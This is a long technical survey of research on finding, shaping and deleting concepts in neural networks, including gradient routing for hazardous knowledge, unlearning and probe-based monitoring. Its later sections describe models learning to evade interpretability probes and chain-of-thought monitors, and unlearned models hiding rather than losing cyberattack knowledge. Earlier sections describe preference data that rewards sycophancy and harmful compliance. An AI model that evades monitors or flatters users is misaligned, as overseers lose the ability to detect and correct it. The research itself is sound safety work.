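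Suppose refusal has a score of −0.10 among questions about weapons and +0.02 elsewhere. The effect is the difference, −0.12, so the data train the model away from refusing on that topic. The subtraction matters because preferred answers may be longer, which raises the scores of many concepts on every topic.

A second version starts from the prompts and identifies what the preferred answers to each kind of prompt have in common. Bhalla and colleagues compared both versions' predictions with the changes DPO produced in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first version's predictions matched closely (R² = 0.9) and the second's less well (R² = 0.58), partly because a cluster of prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

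The audit found pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, flattery in answers about speculative physics, questionable fan fiction, and invented web links in answers on sensitive topics. A developer can read sample pairs from each cluster and decide whether the model should learn the concept, learn more of it, or not learn it.

Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways to act on that decision: filtering, inoculation prompting, steering and a deduction from the reward. They treat all four as one operation, in which something other than the weights accounts for a concept so that the weights don't have to. If a prompt makes a flattering answer four times as likely, it already accounts for log 4, or about 1.39, of that answer's advantage in log probability. The methods are not interchangeable, because filtering can only remove a signal, while a large enough deduction can reverse it.

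In practice, success depended on how separate the concept was:

- **Planted traits.** Bhalla and colleagues rewrote or replaced 5% of the data so that the model acquired odd habits, such as mentioning goblins in half of its answers on a benchmark suite. All four methods reduced the habits, but token filtering did worse on diffuse ones such as formality.
- **Over-styled answers.** They tried to suppress bold text, emojis, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes one at a time, and counted them by searching the text. Token filtering and reward deductions worked best, bringing styling back towards its level before DPO with little loss of ability. But suppressing one kind of formatting usually suppressed the others too. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective and removed less.
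- **Refusals.** DPO made models with 7 to 70 billion weights more willing to fulfil harmful requests. A reward deduction was the only method that fairly consistently reversed this without more refusals of harmless requests. Steering on the preferred answers weakened the refusal direction itself.
- **Sycophancy.** The best intervention lowered flattery about physics on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. On general sycophancy tests the model already scored high before DPO, and a reward deduction only brought it back to roughly that level. Larger deductions damaged its other abilities.

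The fan-fiction case shows one reason for the weak results. Filtering out the matching pairs did not stop DPO from increasing the behaviour. The supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger cluster of similar examples, so the model had probably learned the behaviour there, and related pairs could still amplify it.

### Working backwards from a structure to the data

An audit predicts what a given dataset will teach. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) address the reverse problem of finding data that will produce an internal structure the developer wants. They measure how structures respond to small changes in the data, then solve for the change needed to produce the desired structure.

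The structures in their first experiment are attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To measure one head, they hold all other weights fixed and let that head's weights wander randomly, favouring positions with low loss. The average rise in loss, μ, shows how tightly the data pin the head down. At the same random positions they record the loss on one particular token, relative to the average loss. The head's susceptibility to that token is

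χ = −Cov(rise in loss, relative loss on the token).

The minus sign is there because giving the token more weight steers the wandering away from positions where the token's loss is high. If the overall loss is also high at those positions, μ falls.

With one row per head and one column per token, the susceptibilities form a matrix that links a small change dh in the data mix to the change in the structures, and its inverse gives the data for a desired change:

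dμ = χ dh, and so dh = χ† dμ(target).

The pseudoinverse χ† gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target, or comes closest to it. Suppose adding one unit of stories raises structure A by 2 and does not change B, while adding one unit of code raises both by 1. To raise B by 0.1 and keep A fixed, the developer adds 0.1 units of code and removes 0.05 units of stories.

**Induction circuits.** An induction circuit is a group of attention heads that continues repeated text, for example by predicting "cat" after "the cat … the". *Structural Inference* (2025) found that one of the main patterns in the susceptibilities of a small language model pairs this circuit with repeated word sequences. Wang and Murfet changed the weight of the tokens at that end of the pattern and trained four new models for each setting, with 3 million parameters each. At weight 0, the circuit almost entirely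 failed to form. At weights 2 and 4 it formed earlier, and the models at weight 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The re-weighted models all had a higher loss on ordinary text. The earlier formation is better evidence that the measurement found the relevant tokens than the failure at weight 0, since a model without repeated text would be expected not to learn repetition. No setting re-weighted random tokens for comparison.

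**Bracket matching.** A model had to say whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The 200,000 training strings included none with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order. As with the birds and backgrounds, two rules therefore fit the training data perfectly, checking the nesting and counting the brackets. Testing a model on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned.

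The theory behind patterning predicts which rule training will favour. Each solution has a local learning coefficient λ, which is higher when the data constrain its weights more. Between two solutions with equal loss, the log odds in favour of the first are about (λ₂ − λ₁) log n after n examples, so a gap of 0.5 at n = 10,000 means odds of 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet measured how each training string would shift λ for both rules and looked for strings where the two shifts differed most. They found two kinds, correctly nested strings with two extra closing brackets at the end and strings whose counts of opening and closing brackets differed by two. They increased the share of one kind or the other in the training data and trained 100 models on each dataset.

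On the original data, the models classified 31% of the excluded strings correctly on average. With more "almost nested" strings, this fell to 0.4%, as predicted, so every model had learned to count. With more "almost equal" strings, it rose to 49.7%. The increase was intended, but the explanation for it was wrong. The extra strings were expected to raise λ for counting, but they lowered it for both rules, and more for nesting.

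The relation dμ = χ dh is linear, but real responses curve. If the true response to a change h is 2h − 3h², the linear prediction at h = 0.01 is 0.02, close to the true value of 0.0197. At h = 0.8, the prediction is 1.6 and the true value is −0.32. Wang and Murfet replaced 18% of the training strings in one dataset and about a third in the other, and they suggest that changes of this size may explain the wrong prediction. Inverting the relation makes the problem worse for structures that respond weakly, because they require large changes in the data. The method also assumes that ordinary training favors the same solutions as the theory, and it applies measurements from trained models to new models from their first training step.

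Patterning also takes a lot of compute. Measuring enough tokens for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because training compute grows faster than measurement compute. A small model might also learn to predict susceptibilities, which would reduce the measurement needed. Nobody has yet shown these savings for a model of practical size.

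### Concepts that no single example shows

If retraining on selected data changes a model's behaviour, the selected examples mattered. But the training data may still cause the behaviour even if removing the highest-scoring examples changes nothing.

In a preference dataset of 260,000 pairs, the preferred answer might score higher for flattery by only 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The preferred answer is then the more flattering one in 50.4% of pairs, and no reader could identify the pairs responsible for the effect. If every pair contributes equally to the trained model's flattery, removing the top-scoring 10% leaves about nine-tenths of the effect. The sycophancy that OLMo learned from pairs written by a larger and a smaller model followed much the same pattern.

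*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reports that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept. In the misalignment datasets of Kowal and colleagues, by contrast, half of the examples were faulty by design. How well filtering works thus depends on how concentrated the concept is in the data, which a developer does not know beforehand.

A diffuse concept can still be visible across the whole dataset. In the example, the average lean of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.002, so a test over all the pairs would detect it easily. This supports audits like that of Bhalla and colleagues, which compare averages over many pairs, and patterning, which Wang and Murfet recommend partly because one pattern can be spread over many examples. Both can miss a concept that their features or chosen structures do not capture. Even when an audit finds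 such a lean, the developer may have no particular examples to delete, and would then have to change the loss, the reward or the activations.

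## Experiments that give a concept a fixed place in the network from the start

Filtering fails when it misses some of the examples that teach a concept. Another approach keeps those examples in the training data and reserves part of the network for what they teach. If the network stores the concept only there, developers can later remove it by deleting that part, without having to locate the concept with a probe or a difference of means.

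### Anchoring a concept to a direction

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) chose a direction for a concept before training, then trained the network to represent the concept along it (*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, ICLR 2026 workshop). They used small autoencoders, networks that encode their input as a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. The inputs were colours, given as red, green and blue values, and the concept was "red". The network encoded each colour as an activation of four numbers.

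The network first normalises each activation z by dividing it by its length, so that every colour lies on a sphere of radius one and the dot product of two activations measures their similarity. Two penalties then join the reconstruction error in the loss:

separation = average of (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs in a batch,

anchor = 1 − ẑ · v, for examples labelled red.

Here ẑ is the normalised activation and v = (1, 0, 0, 0) is the chosen direction. A pair of colours with similarity 0.99 adds 0.37 to the separation sum and a pair with similarity 0.9 adds only 0.00003, so this term spreads out colours that nearly coincide and has almost no effect on the rest. The anchor term is zero when a red example points exactly along v. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) carried the label, and the labels were deliberately noisy, but unlabelled reds still ended up near the anchor. For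 a concept that needs more than one direction, a similar term draws labelled examples towards a chosen set of axes. With about 108 labels for vivid colours, it arranged the hues in a wheel.

### What suppression and deletion did to red

Fraser and Wielopolski suppressed red temporarily by projecting v out of the activation. The reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.284, while the errors for lime, cyan, purple and the greys stayed at 0. For colours close to red, the error increased in proportion to the square of their similarity to red.

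To delete red permanently, they zeroed the weights that write and read the first of the four numbers. This destroyed cyan along with red, because nothing had stopped the network from using that number for other colours. They then trained networks with five numbers and two more penalties that pushed every example, red or not, away from the first axis. These penalties were strong early in training and weaker later, when the anchor drew red into the empty space. Deletion now raised the error for red to 0.343 and left cyan intact.

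The paper describes these errors as approaching theoretical bounds. Pure red is (1, 0, 0), so the mean squared error would be 0.25 if the network returned middle grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and would average 1/3 if it returned a random colour. These are the errors expected if the network falls back on grey or random colours, not upper limits. Both measured errors slightly exceed them, and a network that turned red into cyan would have an error of 1. The network therefore rebuilds red about as badly as if it were guessing.

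A bad reconstruction does not show that the information is gone. The projection shortens an activation with score s along v from length 1 to √(1 − s²), so a new decoder could estimate how red a colour was from the length alone. Fraser and Wielopolski raise a related worry that, after deletion, unusually small activations before normalisation might reveal which inputs the developer had targeted.

The headline figures also come from the most selective of the best networks among 60 training runs, a choice that a developer training one large model would not have. Selectivity here is R², the fit between the damage to each colour and its similarity to red. Across all runs it was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression and 0.86 ± 0.15 for deletion.

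Language models raise problems that the colour networks avoid. In the autoencoder, everything the decoder receives passes through four or five numbers. In a language model, each layer adds its result to a running total of earlier results, and attention heads can fetch information from earlier tokens, so the concept may bypass an anchored layer. Similarity between colours is easy to compute, but flattery has no such scale and may need many more labels. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later post about the same work, argues that anchoring creates no pressure to hide a concept, because it only affects where the network represents it. That is true of the anchor term, but the extra penalties needed for clean deletion push red itself off its axis early in training.

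### Routing the updates

A developer can also control which weights learn from which data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies gradients by a mask during backpropagation. The mask depends on the training example, and a value of 1 lets the gradient through a connection while 0 blocks it. The network still uses all its weights to make predictions during training.

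An invented example shows how this can help when labels are missing. A network outputs a + b, where b belongs to the reserved part, and the correct output for examples about a hazardous subject is 1. Both numbers start at 0, and ordinary training raises each to 0.5, so deleting b leaves half of what the model learned. If every hazardous example is labelled and updates only b, then b reaches 1 and deleting it leaves nothing. If half of the examples are unlabelled and update both numbers, b grows twice as fast as a and reaches 2/3 while a reaches 1/3, so deleting b leaves a third. Filtering out only the labelled half would let a reach 1, because the model can learn the same thing from the remaining examples.

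Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part accounts for the concept, unlabelled examples leave less error for the other weights to learn from. Preventative steering relies on the same principle, but the added vector accounts for the concept instead.

In their most direct test of where information went, an autoencoder learned to store the handwritten digits 0–4 in one half of its activation and 5–9 in the other. A new decoder, trained only on the second half of the activation, could rebuild 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. In a language model with 303 million weights, they routed the updates for the token "California" to a single number in the activations of layers 6 to 18. That number also came to favour "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose updates they had not routed.

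Removing hazardous knowledge was harder. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "RNA" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The deletion damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text to repair the damage, and on two biology examples to try to recover the knowledge. The remaining increases were 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on web text, a selective but modest effect.

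Routing can also separate behaviours. In a small grid game, an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost, but the trainer could check which one it reached in only some episodes. The agent could observe which squares the trainer could check. Ordinary training taught it to avoid ghosts on those squares and to seek nearby ghosts elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues sent each checked episode's update to either a diamond module or a ghost module, then ran the agent with the diamond module alone. With checks on 5% of squares, this method did about as well as the other methods did with checks on six times as many.

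### Successors for hazardous knowledge

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced selective gradient masking, which changes the routing rule so that it blocks updates to the weights directly. In a Wikipedia experiment with a model of 254 million weights, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in every layer for biology.

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
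|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

The unlabelled group contained 90% of the non-biology articles, some of which inevitably contain biology. Two comparison models were trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other also without those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given loss on general subjects, the routed model predicted biology worse than either filtered model. Routing carried a penalty equivalent to about 5% of the training compute.

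To measure relearning, the researchers deleted the routed model's reserved weights, then fine-tuned each model on text that was half biology until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 50 steps for the model unlearned with RMU, 325 for the weakly filtered model, and 350 for both the strictly filtered and routed models. The routed model may have resisted relearning partly because it was slightly worse overall. In the later stages, it relearned at about the same rate as a filtered model stopped early at the same general loss.

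A second experiment tested missing labels. The model learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, and the goal was to remove Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model did as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was about 0.7%, compared with 100% for a filter that misses the same text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though these are all tiny models trained on simple stories.

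Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, reserved separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, so that a provider could switch a subject on for vetted users and leave it out for everyone else. They measure a model's knowledge of a subject as the fraction of a full training run that an ordinary model needs to predict that subject equally well, so a lower score means better removal. One run of an 800-million-weight model matched five separately filtered models with a fifth of the training compute, and it also let a provider switch on any combination of subjects.

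In a test with half of the labels missing, the routed model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for filtering. The researchers used a smaller model and smaller modules for this test, and general performance was slightly lower than with filtering (0.96 against 0.99). On children's stories with complete labels, fine-tuning raised the score on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 for the routed model and from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering. For a model that had unlearned the topics after training, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost a full recovery.

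The gap between the routed and ordinary models on the removed subject widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and Roland and colleagues caution that larger models still have more knowledge of a removed subject in absolute terms. Their attacker had only about half a million tokens of text on each subject. They do not know whether instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would preserve the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models.

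Reserving a module for each document becomes impractical when a developer may need to remove any one of millions of documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer, so each pool neuron served about 75,000 articles. Another 500 neurons were active for every article. Switching off an article's combination removed facts found only in that article and kept facts it shared with others, much as retraining without the article did.

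In a separate model, Ghosal and colleagues removed the Harry Potter books in the same way. When they fine-tuned it on part of the books, it relearned them at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them. When unlearning was instead applied after training, fine-tuning undid it within ten steps. The design can remove only the units that the developer defined before training, so it cannot directly remove, say, one person's details scattered over many articles.

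### Naming concepts in the architecture

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, gives thousands of concepts a labelled place in its language model Steerling-8B. According to the company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, its software assigned more than 33,000 named concepts to over a trillion tokens of training text. An added concept module takes up 4% of the model's 8 billion weights.

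Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain how the module works. An ordinary language model turns its last activation h directly into a score for each possible token. The concept module first computes how active each concept is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and builds a replacement for h by adding up the concepts' vectors in those proportions. The score of token y is then

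score(y) = Σ cᵢ (eᵢ · o_y),

where cᵢ is the activity of concept i, eᵢ is its vector and o_y holds the output weights for y. If a concept has activity 0.8 and eᵢ · o_y = 2.5, it adds 2 to the score. Setting its activity to zero removes exactly that amount, which divides the token's odds against an unaffected token by about 7.4.

The sum also includes many unnamed concepts, because a list of names cannot cover everything a language model needs. Training uses four losses. The first is the usual prediction loss, the second teaches the module which named concepts occur in a passage, and the third penalises covariance between the named and unnamed parts. The fourth trains the unnamed part to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the labelled concepts. If the labels miss flattery in a passage, the remainder includes it, and the unnamed part learns to represent it. The covariance penalty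 discourages this, but covariance measures only linear relations, so the penalty could miss a nonlinear encoding. The released model also has a residual channel that bypasses the concepts.

The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It also reports that the concept and residual parts became more independent as its models grew, and that probes detected concepts better in the concept part. Better detection there does not show that the residual part lacks the concept. A stronger test would set a named concept to zero, then train a new probe on everything else that reaches the output. Even if that probe found nothing, the concept would still be available to the earlier layers, because the module comes after the last layer.

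### What the design fixes and what only tests can show

| Design | Fixed by construction | Known only from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | After deletion, the reserved number is always zero | Whether the other numbers still carry the concept |
| Selective gradient masking | Labelled biology never updates the other weights | What the other weights learn from unlabelled biology |
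| Separate modules (Roland and colleagues) | Labelled text on one subject never updates another subject's module | What the shared weights learn about each subject |
| Neuron combinations (Ghosal and colleagues) | Each article activates only its own combination in the pool | What the neurons active for every article retain |
| Steerling-8B | How much each concept adds to a token's score | Whether unnamed concepts or the residual duplicate a named one |

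Selective gradient masking comes closest to a guarantee. If every text had a correct label, the other weights would learn only from the texts that a perfect filter would keep, and always with the reserved weights at zero. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model would contain nothing learned from the labelled biology, regardless of where networks tend to store concepts. The unlabelled group weakens this because it trains all the weights together, so what the reserved weights have learned affects the updates to the others.

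Roland and colleagues gave up this strict separation to get better models. In their main experiment, the shared weights also learned from about half of the batches on hazardous subjects. On the children's stories, blocking all such updates gave scores of 0.90 on general topics and 0.69 on removed ones, while allowing them all gave 0.97 and 0.89. They also tried training the shared weights on general text alone, freezing them, and adding a small adapter for each subject. With complete labels, this performed about as well as their main method and kept all labelled hazardous text out of the shared weights. With half of the labels missing, it did no better than filtering.

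Most of these designs need data sorted by subject or source. When a tendency is spread thinly over a whole preference dataset, as OLMo's sycophancy is, there is no obvious set of examples to route. Absorption might help if a few clear examples resembled the rest, but none of these experiments tried it on such a diffuse tendency.

Complete separation also doesn't remove what a model can infer from permitted data. When Ghosal and colleagues retrained a model without an article, it could still predict some facts that appeared only in that article, apparently from related knowledge. Shilov and colleagues add that a user can supply the missing information in a prompt, however the weights are arranged.

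## Tests of whether a suppressed concept is still in the model

When developers reserve part of a network for a concept, only tests can show what the rest of the network has learned about it. Tests are also needed after training with a penalty, a detector reward or preventative steering. A model that has stopped flattering users may have lost its representation of flattery, or it may still represent flattery without acting on it. Counting flattering answers does not distinguish these cases. A low detector score is even weaker evidence, because training can change the activations so that the score falls while the model continues to flatter users.

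Whether developers want the concept to remain depends on their aim. After training against harmful answers, a model that still recognises harm can refuse dangerous requests, and a monitor can still look for harm in its activations. But if developers tried to delete knowledge about cyberattacks, finding that knowledge in the model means the attempt failed.

### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues ask how much of the original detector a developer must replace before the concept becomes readable again. They use five levels, each allowing one more change than the last.

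| Level | Reader | What the developer may change | What it suggests if easier levels fail and this one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original probe | Nothing | The original detector still works |
| 2 | Refitted linear probe | The probe's weights | Training moved the concept to another direction |
| 3 | Nonlinear probe | Also the type of probe | The layer holds the concept in a nonlinear encoding |
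| 4 | Probe at another layer | Also the layer | The concept is readable elsewhere in the model |
| 5 | Separate model | Also the model | The text shows the concept, whether or not the trained model represents it |

At levels 1 to 3, the probe reads the layer where training intervened. If a method deletes part of the activation, the probe receives only what is left.

The invented two-number layer shows how level 1 can fail while level 2 succeeds. The original probe has weights (1, −1) and gives every plain answer 0 and every flattering answer 2. Suppose training against this probe changes the network so that flattery adds 2 to the second number instead of the first. Flattering answers now score −2, and the probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0. A refitted probe with weights (−1, 1) has an AUROC of 1. If flattery could instead be detected only from the product of the two numbers, no linear probe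 would find it and the developer would need level 3.

Reusing the original probe requires no new data, but refitting it requires labelled examples with and without the concept. Even if none of these tests finds the concept, the model may still contain it in a form they can't detect. Fel and colleagues note that training might spread a concept over several layers or tokens, or mix it with several other features, and that each case would probably need a different kind of monitor.

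### The original probe before and after training

The answer-file and harmfulness experiments compared training that passed gradients through the detector's score with training that used the score only as a number in the reward. The table also includes the sycophancy experiment, which penalised reliance. The answer-file results are in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of forbidden file openings the probe flags and the share of permitted actions it passes, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other results are in AUROC.

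| Training | Original probe before | Original probe after | Refitted linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer file, gradients through the score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Answer file, other versions | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, gradients through the probe, 50 updates | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmfulness, same method on Mistral, 400 updates | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |
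| Sycophancy, reliance penalty | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |

Training that passes gradients through a probe can leave that probe almost useless while a new one works nearly as well as the old one did. After 400 updates, the original harmfulness probe ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. On the Llama version that Fel and colleagues selected for its low harmfulness, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.52. Using the same probe's score as a reward instead kept its AUROC at 0.84–0.86.

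If training lowers every score by the same amount, harmful examples fall below the old threshold and balanced accuracy drops, but the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. Moving the threshold could repair that. It would not have repaired the harmfulness probe, which also no longer reliably ranked harmful examples above harmless ones.

To check that the gradient was responsible, Fel and colleagues took a loss that lowered the harm score of the model's output, computed on a frozen copy, and added a second loss through the original probe on the model being trained. Adding the second loss lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each harmfulness setting had only one run, but the effect appeared in both models and resembles the one in the answer-file experiment, which averaged three runs.

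Switching the old monitor to another layer would not have solved the problem. The loss acted at layer 19, but its gradient passed back through the earlier layers, so the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upward. Training through the probe also made the activations longer. The training program ignored any token whose activation was more than twice the original median length, so it eventually left some tokens out of the loss, and the loss could be low for that reason.

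A probe can keep working after the concept's direction has turned a long way. On Mistral, the difference of means for harmfulness turned by up to 62° when training used gradients through the probe and by about 50° when the reward came from a frozen copy, but in the second case the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. In the two-number layer, suppose flattery now moves activations along (0.6, −0.8) instead of (1, 0), a turn of about 53°. The old probe (1, −1) gives a shift of 2 along the new direction a score of 2.8, so it separates the answers better than before. A developer therefore has to test a monitor's accuracy to know whether it still works.

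The answer-file and harmfulness figures also come from activations recorded while each trained model read transcripts from the original model or answers from an existing dataset, rather than text it wrote itself. This makes the comparison fair, because every model processes the same text, but it can overstate how well a monitor would catch the trained model's own misconduct. Suppose a detector flags 90% of cheats and training removes exactly those cheats. The detector still catches 90% on the old transcripts, but it catches none of the cheating that remains. This could happen even when no gradient passes through the detector's score.

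### A background that linear probes could not find

In the bird classifiers, the outcome depended on the layer and the form of the penalty. When Fel and colleagues trained the whole network and penalised reliance on the background at the last layer, the original background detector's AUROC stayed near 1 under the gradient and noise penalties. It fell to near chance under the penalties that gave the highest accuracy on birds. Refitted nonlinear probes also failed under those penalties, which suggests that the last layer had stopped representing the background.

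The form of the penalty can explain the difference. Gradient times input is a product, so the network can bring it to zero either by becoming insensitive to the background or by shrinking the activation's component along the background direction. The plain gradient penalty depends only on the sensitivity, so it does not directly push the network to shrink the component. A developer who wants to monitor the background afterwards therefore has a reason to choose the gradient penalty, even if it lowers accuracy slightly.

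At an intermediate layer, the original detector's AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 1.0 under all the penalties. The researchers also tried to delete the background at that layer with LEACE, a method that changes activations so that examples with and without a concept have the same average. This mostly hid the background from linear probes but did not remove it. The original direction's AUROC was 0.44 and a refitted linear probe's was 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

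LEACE made the average activations for land and water backgrounds equal, but the activations still varied along different directions for each background. A nonlinear layer can turn this difference in spread into a difference in averages. A developer who checked only linear probes at the treated layer would have concluded that the background was gone, even though later layers could recover it and use it to classify birds.

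### Fresh probes after successful and failed training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests whether newly fitted linear probes can still detect harm and dishonesty. Libon and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer and reported the best one, so the probe's layer could change as well as its weights. For harmfulness, the AUROC was 0.88 on the original Mistral and 0.89 on the original Llama, and 0.85–0.90 after training with continuously updated probes. For honesty, it went from 0.99 to 0.98–0.99. This is consistent with Fel and colleagues' finding that the same kind of training ruins the original probe, because Libon and colleagues tested new probes.

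Fresh probes detected harmfulness just as well in the runs with frozen probes, where the models kept giving harmful answers, so a fresh probe's success does not show that training improved the behaviour. In those runs, the old probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers had fallen together, so the two groups remained separate. Harmfulness also remained detectable when new probes were fitted from scratch after each update, although it became harder to detect in some later layers.

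The new probes also worked on most text from other sources. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples from each source, harmfulness probes had AUROCs of 0.91–1.00 on the fine-tuning prompts, the evaluation prompts and an independent dataset. Honesty probes reached 0.99–1.00 on the fine-tuning and independent data but only 0.69–0.72 on MASK, the benchmark on which honesty had improved. The original model's probe had reached only 0.73 there, so training did not cause the weakness, but a developer could not rely on such a probe to catch lies like those in MASK.

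In one example from Libon and colleagues, a trained model answered a harmful request with a dessert recipe, and a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". They take this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable. But the recipe was harmless, so the probe may have been responding to the word itself, and a monitor that flagged single tokens would have raised a false alarm.

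### A feature hidden by one number

Probes show that information is present, but not why the model stopped using it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies the reason in a network small enough to trace every contribution. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, and the researchers placed two of them, A and B, in opposite directions along the same line. Deleting that line would remove both. The researchers instead trained the network to stop reconstructing B while still reconstructing the other features.

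The output for B is zero when its internal score is negative and equals the score otherwise. Suppose the score is m + b, where m is the amount of B, between 0.2 and 1, and b is a fixed number called the bias. If training lowers b to −1.2, the output is always zero. Raising b to −0.1 then gives outputs from 0.1 to 0.9 that increase with m, because the score still depends on m.

In 100 such networks, suppression lowered the AUROC for detecting B from the output to 0.505. Restoring only B's earlier bias raised it to 0.815, but detection still caught only 35.5% of the inputs with B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. This matters for interpreting the AUROCs in the other experiments, because a monitor that runs on many ordinary conversations must raise few false alarms, and a probe with an AUROC near 0.85 may miss most of the cases it is meant to detect at a 1% rate.

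In another repair, the researchers replaced the negative score with its absolute value. The output for B became large, but it rose more when only A was present. The output was not useful for detecting B, with an AUROC of 0.159 on mixed inputs. If a test measures only whether a suppressed output returns, a general increase can look like recovery, so the test also needs inputs in which the concept is absent.

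The first experiment froze the part of the network that represents B, so the signal was bound to survive there. When the researchers let that part train as fast as the rest, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501, and a linear probe of the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe, made of many small decision trees, still reached 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the activations reduced it to 0.502, so the information about B that remained was too faint to survive a small disturbance.

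The vector that represents B shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025 even when only the other 15 outputs were trained. It kept its full length when B was absent from the training inputs. The model represents all the features with the same four numbers, so B disturbs the reconstruction of the others without helping to predict them, and training reduces this disturbance by shrinking B's vector. Concepts in a language model are seldom independent in this way. Knowledge about cyberattacks, for example, helps to predict ordinary text about computers, so training on that text could weaken the concept less, or even preserve it.

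Samanta and colleagues state that their results do not establish how language models behave. Restoring the bias also requires a saved copy of the network from before suppression. Even at this scale, the result varied with the design. With an extra layer, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only to 0.538. With a smoother output function that does not cut negative scores to zero, suppression made the output for B about 20 times smaller but left its AUROC at 0.851, so the concept remained readable in the output itself.

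### Language models after unlearning

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also found that language models can score poorly on a test without having lost the knowledge it covers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they examined 23 public models that had gone through unlearning, which is later training intended to remove particular knowledge. They used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help in a cyberattack. The models scored near chance on the usual version of the test and kept their general performance.

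Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most questions the original model had answered correctly. These are counts of models, not unlearning methods. The other nine models may also retain knowledge that was not detected by this comparison.

The methods with the best scores on the usual test worked like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text, which added noise that disrupted the answer. With other methods, including one that simply trains the model to raise its loss on the unwanted text, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the final layer. These methods also damaged performance on unrelated text.

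Restoring a small group of the altered neurons recovered lost answers in some models, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. Inc. Russia reports that restoring a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 was enough for partial recovery. Someone who has the original weights would not need to repair the unlearned model, so the repair matters mainly as evidence of how little the training had changed. The study did not test whether the models could help someone carry out an attack.

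An attacker without the original weights may have other ways to recover suppressed knowledge. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) notes that hostile prompts or renewed training often bring it back, and suggests that this is partly because unlearning methods overlook the embedding layer, which turns each token into its first activation. Shone and Dunlap propose separating dangerous knowledge during the original training, as the designs with reserved modules do. The relearning tests used on those designs are harder to pass than multiple-choice tests, because they measure how much new training a model needs to regain the knowledge.

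### Whether to train on the detectors at all

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers should never train on signals from interpretability tools, because a model may learn to evade the tools without behaving better, and developers would then lose their means of checking it. Baker and colleagues (2025) had similarly found that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can change that reasoning while the misbehaviour continues.

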